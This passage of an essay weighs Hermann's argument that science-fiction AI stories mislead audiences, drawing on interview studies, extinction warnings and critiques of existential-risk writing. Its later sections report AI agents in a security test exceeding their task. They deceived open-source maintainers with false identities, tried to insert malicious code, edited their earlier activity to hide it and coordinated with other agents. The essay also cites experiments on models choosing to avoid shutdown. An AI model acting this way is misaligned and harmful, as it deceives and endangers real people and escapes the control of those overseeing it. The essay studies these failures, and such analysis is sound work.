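This counts against a simple version of Hermann's worry, in which hearing about machines in human terms is enough to make people quickly forget who made them. It counts less against her worry about films, because an actor's face may influence viewers in ways that a verb in an explanatory article can't, and people watch films over many years. Hou and colleagues also allow that small effects could build up with repeated exposure.

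### Interviews in Budapest

The most useful evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which cites Hermann for the criticism that stories of AI turning on humanity distract from present risks. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of them studying science or engineering. They conducted half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. The students imagined a bad future and a good future with AI, however unlikely, and in a separate part of the interview said what they expected to happen. This let the researchers distinguish what science fiction helped the students imagine from what it led them to believe.

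Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked the genre. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had already brought it up themselves. When asked for a bad future, one student answered "Like the Matrix!" and assumed the interviewer would understand. About a third of the students used films as shorthand like this. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People who had never watched the films also picked up their stories through jokes, the internet and friends.

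Few of the students took the films as forecasts. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought that it contained some truth but exaggerated it. They expected the extreme scenarios in 100 or 200 years, if at all. Several students, with no training in the genre, explained that films need conflict to attract an audience, which is also Hermann's point about dramatic means. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films excessively negative.

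The students found it much harder to imagine good futures than bad ones. Their bad futures had plots, with uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who were no longer needed, while the good ones were mostly short and vague, or extended the present with robots that washed dishes and cleaned. Across all the interviews, the only science fiction they drew on for a positive picture was *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it largely to the stories available.

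These interviews give much more support to Hermann's claim that science fiction distracts people from real problems with AI than to her worry that people take it literally. The Budapest students mostly did not mistake fictional AI for real AI, but they thought about the films a great deal. Vivid, distant disasters came easily to mind, while biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs got less attention, especially in the earlier interviews. Hermann treats this distraction as a result of literal reading, but the interviews suggest that films can distract people who don't take them literally.

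Even this support is limited. The interviewers asked for "a very negative future" decades away, so an answer about a biased recruitment program would not have fit the question. The sample was small, young and educated, and a different group might be more credulous. The distraction also seems to fade with experience. By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. But some thought AI's rapid progress made the films seem more plausible.

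Vicsek and Pinter also raise the possibility, which Hermann doesn't consider, that people dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like a film. If so, a film can mislead even a viewer who knows it is fiction.

### Fiction for policy makers

Hermann's warning about policy makers has the least evidence behind it, because none of these studies set out to measure what legislators or officials believe. She mentions that Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, had a public conversation with the robot Sophia in 2018, and points out that Sophia's actions were limited and scripted. The event presented Sophia as a conversation partner, but it isn't evidence of what Merkel believed about the robot.

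Some researchers think policy makers should read more science fiction. Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, agrees with Hermann about the familiar stories. Young and Carpenter were replying to an article in which he called the killer-robot narrative a dangerous way to think about AI. But Finn's remedy is better fiction. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) argues that a well-made story lets readers feel what living in a possible future would be like because it combines anticipation with empathy.

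In November 2018 his university and the think tank New America started a project based on this principle. In *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"*, New America (2018) called storytelling a powerful tool for helping policy makers adapt to new technology, but complained that fiction kept recycling *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. The project led to the article by Hudson and colleagues. Besides their interviews and their analysis of almost 100 works, they held a workshop and commissioned six new works of fiction, with response essays, on "intelligence" and "justice". The online magazine *Slate* published them in 2019 and 2020.

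Hudson and colleagues concluded that AI remains "deeply ambiguous" in both policy and culture. People find it difficult to govern because they struggle to say where machine intelligence begins and ends or how much agency it has. Hermann is more certain, since she treats it as a fact that machines have no intentions. The two sides are closer on the use of fiction, because she accepts it as inspiration and as a thought experiment and objects only when people use it to forecast or assess technology. A story written for officials about the near future is bound to come close to such uses. Whether these stories leave officials better informed is a question for evidence, as is whether *The Terminator* misleads them.

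Even people who fear advanced AI have found the Terminator a nuisance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, kept seeing the character in press coverage of its early work on AI risk, according to Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*. The institute has also organised contests for stories set in a plausible and positive 2045.

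## How has the argument been used in the dispute over AI risk?

Hermann's warning holds only if audiences take films literally and the films are wrong about AI, since a literal reading of an accurate film would not mislead anyone. In 2021 she took it for granted that the films were wrong, which was easier to do with the AI of that time than it is now.

### Hermann's list of real risks

Hermann starts from the claim that "machines do not have intentions". AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was highly complex, but she says it had no personal interests, feelings or consciousness. In her view, AI systems follow human interests, so a film about a computer with a will of its own fundamentally misrepresents the technology.

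Johnson and Verdicchio, who coined "sociotechnical blindness", count people as part of an AI system: the researchers, those who set up the institutions in which the program runs, and those who monitor it, maintain it and step in when something goes wrong. By this definition, no AI system is autonomous. Someone who sees only the program will believe that it came about "without human intervention" and will speculate about what it might do next. One of Hermann's footnotes shows what such a person misses. Amazon had an internal recruiting tool that learned from past data to rate men as the best candidates for technical jobs. The bias came from an industry that had mostly hired men, though a screenwriter might have attributed it to the tool's own hostility towards women.

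Hermann worries about risks in which some person or institution gains from the machine or has failed to check it. Governments and companies use AI to score, nudge and watch people. Biased systems entrench sexism, racism and the mistreatment of the poor, and companies exploit the workers who prepare the data. Her list does not include a machine that does something its makers and users would all have stopped.

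Hermann doesn't discuss the risk of human extinction in the article. She comes closest when she complains that *The Guardian*'s short film encourages talk of "AI supremacy and Singularity", the idea that machines will soon surpass us. Most of her claims are about what AI could do at the time, so they leave open what it might do later, although she says once that the films give a wrong impression of what it can do "now and in future".

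### The extinction warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. People who built AI were now warning in earnest of a danger similar to one that Hermann had told film audiences not to take literally.

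In her 2024 essay on universities, Hermann interprets such warnings much as she interprets Skynet. She has no doubt that AI demands global attention, but says the warnings "also serve as metaphors" for inhumane institutions and ideologies. The 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaces Aldous Huxley's human rulers with an AI called Indra, which she takes as a sign that AI is now the image of unaccountable power. She also quotes Kim Stanley Robinson's remark that science itself is "the artificial intelligence we fear will take over". On this reading, people who fear a runaway machine are uneasy about science and technology that already seem to be outside their control and to serve power and profit.

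Hermann also asks whether the warnings about AI are "more than just a marketing ploy" and a distraction from privacy, copyright and working conditions. She leaves the question open, but notes that some of the people who warn against unrestricted AI are also developing it, and she borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for this.

The essay extends the metaphorical reading well beyond Hermann's 2021 use of it, from fiction to sincere warnings such as Hinton's. When someone says in earnest that a technology could kill us, we can ask what else the fear expresses, but we still have to ask whether it is true. Hermann's "also" suggests that she would accept this. The suspicion of marketing fits company heads with models to sell better than it fits the academics who signed, and even a self-interested warning can be correct. If Altman believes the statement and builds the technology regardless, we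 can criticise him for it, but his conduct is hardly a reason to worry less about AI.

### Does it matter that the idea came from a novel?

Heffernan goes much further than Hermann, arguing that the fear of superintelligent machines is itself a literal reading of fiction and that this reading damages the world. She cites Hermann in a footnote for a fairly narrow point, that science communicators should be careful with science fiction tropes.

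Heffernan traces the idea to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that destroys 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve and take over. Butler later said he was mocking the "specious misuse of analogy" between machines and living things. But in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. In the 1960s his wartime colleague Irving John Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" and said that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Heffernan then follows the idea through the extropians, a small movement that hoped technology would defeat death, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the research institutes that technology billionaires helped to fund. She thinks that believers fear rogue machines to avoid facing the harm their industry does to society and the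 climate.

Heffernan's history is valuable, and it shows how a joke about a mangle ended up in the founding literature of AI. But an idea can come from fiction and still be true, as when Jules Verne wrote about men travelling around the Moon about a century before NASA sent them. Turing also gives reasons in the passage that Heffernan quotes: machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. These may be poor reasons, but a critic has to answer them as well as show where Turing found his example. Her comparison with climate science is more damaging, and it was a fair demand for evidence. Climate scientists have spent decades collecting measurements, she says, while those who warn about AI often offer a story in place of proof.

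Grba (2025) quotes Hermann at length in *Insidious Imaginaries*, but the passage is about science fiction as a genre and the novum, not AI risk. Grba also cites her for the view that AI in science fiction can supply thought experiments but no valid forecasts. Grba's case against existential risk studies, the academic field that examines threats to humanity's survival, depends on other arguments. One is that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to invent the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose.

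That argument doesn't address a common version of the worry, which also goes back to Bostrom. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system might seek them even if power isn't its goal. Grba finds part of this plausible in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears that engineers will hand critical tasks to systems they can't control. But Grba objects that Russell ignores the flawed and harmful systems that people already use. Hermann would agree, but Russell could be right about future systems even if he has neglected current ones.

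Better evidence for Hermann's side comes from *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none of them discussed the money, chips, data centres and institutions that any future AI would depend on. Most treated AI as a lone agent whose abilities keep growing. This is sociotechnical blindness among scholars, and the review quotes Johnson and Verdicchio on how little understanding lies behind such scenarios. Some papers made consciousness the turning point, and one divided the future into the time before and after machines become conscious of themselves.

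The review leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate this debate, and its search ended in September 2024. Bareis and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap. They say that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. That may be true of extinction, but researchers can test whether AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, which the Center for AI Safety also warns could happen.

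### Strong and weak stories

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) make a similar but milder complaint in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, published in the same journal as Hermann's article. They distinguish "strong" narratives, in which AI has human or superhuman faculties, from "weak" ones about existing systems that do particular jobs, such as translation or face recognition. They want public debate to pay much more attention to the weak ones.

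Their distinction is between kinds of story, while Hermann's is between ways of reading the same story, and the two work well together. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is about a voice assistant and surveillance, so someone who took it literally would learn something about the dangers Hermann lists. Reading a story literally does the damage she describes only when the story shows a kind of AI that doesn't exist.

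Policy documents often mix grand talk about AI with attention to ordinary harms. A draft report from a European Parliament committee likened AI to a fifth element, on a par with earth, air, fire and water. But Bory and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates specific uses in areas such as biometrics, education, public services and border control. This is similar to Hermann's own list, so grand talk did not stop European legislators from dealing with ordinary harms. Bory and colleagues still fear that talk of losing control will draw attention away from such harms.

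They concede that nobody can rule out the more dramatic futures, since we can't predict how AI will develop. They also classify every existing system as weak, which is harder to defend now that a single model can research a stranger, write code and compose messages to persuade the stranger to accept the code.

Some of the people who campaign hardest about advanced AI agree with Hermann that it has no human intentions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. Yet Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, objects to the popular picture of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul". She told Hilden that AI systems have "no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". Someone can evidently accept this and still be afraid, because a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal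 could do harm without hating anyone. If we dismiss this fear because it reminds us of *The Terminator*, we make the mistake that Vicsek and Pinter warned about, because we are still basing our view of the risk on a film.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

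Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but in the worst case, one tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

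In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported on simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Mythos 5's reasoning treated real people as fictional, which is the reverse of Hermann's fear that people would take fiction for reality.

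AISI (2026) regards the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits. How common such failures are is hard to say. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But in many of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach the internet, so the low count is weak evidence of how models behave when they can.

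None of this is evidence that the models were conscious. Hermann writes of a "fully autonomous/conscious" robot, but autonomy and consciousness are different. An agent is autonomous, in the ordinary engineering sense, if it chooses steps that nobody specified, and conscious if it experiences anything. It can therefore open fake accounts autonomously without being conscious.

Whether Hermann's claim about intentions holds depends on what counts as an intention. If an intention is a felt wish, AISI's findings don't contradict her. If it is only a goal that a system pursues by means it has selected, then Mythos 5 had something very like one, and the claim no longer holds. In that second sense, a viewer who took Ava in *Ex Machina* literally would have been right to expect that a machine might deceive people to reach a goal, though they would have had no grounds for believing in her feelings.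 An important difference is that Ava wants to escape, while the agents were working on a task that people had given them. A failed attack on a software project is also far less serious than human extinction.

### Who is responsible?

Hermann's framework supports a good reply to all this, which is to look at what the people involved did. Anthropic built the model. AISI's staff deliberately connected it to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In a number of runs, they had also misconfigured the instructions, so the exercise seemed impossible to solve within its limits. They had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough, and nobody monitored the runs live. An account that says only that "the AI attacked" leaves out all these people, the same omission Johnson and Verdicchio complained of.

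AISI admits that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. Its remedies are tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution. In the four earlier cases, too, a misconfiguration had left the models online although, according to their instructions, they were offline.

But human error doesn't explain everything. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went beyond the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve it properly. Hermann usually asks whose interests a machine serves. This agent was working on AISI's task, but neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted it to attack strangers. Her claim that AI systems follow human interests describes why people build them, but it doesn't guarantee what the systems will do.

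People can be responsible for what an AI does even when it acts autonomously, just as an owner is to blame when their dog bites the postman. But the owner needs to know that dogs bite in order to guard against it. AISI had given the agents no specific instruction against manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed one. People who are sure that machines only carry out human wishes are less likely to take such precautions. Hermann could add the risk that AI will act against human wishes to her list and still hold that people are answerable for what AI does.

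### Stories as training data

Fiction may also influence AI in a way that Hermann's article doesn't consider, because companies train language models on text that includes stories about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models that differed only in their training text about AI. They gave the models scenarios with a choice between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, including characters such as HAL 9000, reduced this to 31 percent, and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to the ordinary text reduced it to 9 percent. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent, but had no effect on questions those documents hadn't covered. After further training as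 an assistant, the benefit of the good examples remained, but the model with the extra bad examples chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model. The filter removed news and research along with fiction, so the experiment can't show what films and novels contribute, and choosing between two written options is a much simpler test than acting on the internet. If stories do have this effect, teaching audiences to read them as metaphors won't prevent it. AISI doesn't attribute Mythos 5's actions to stories, and says the agent was trying to complete its task.
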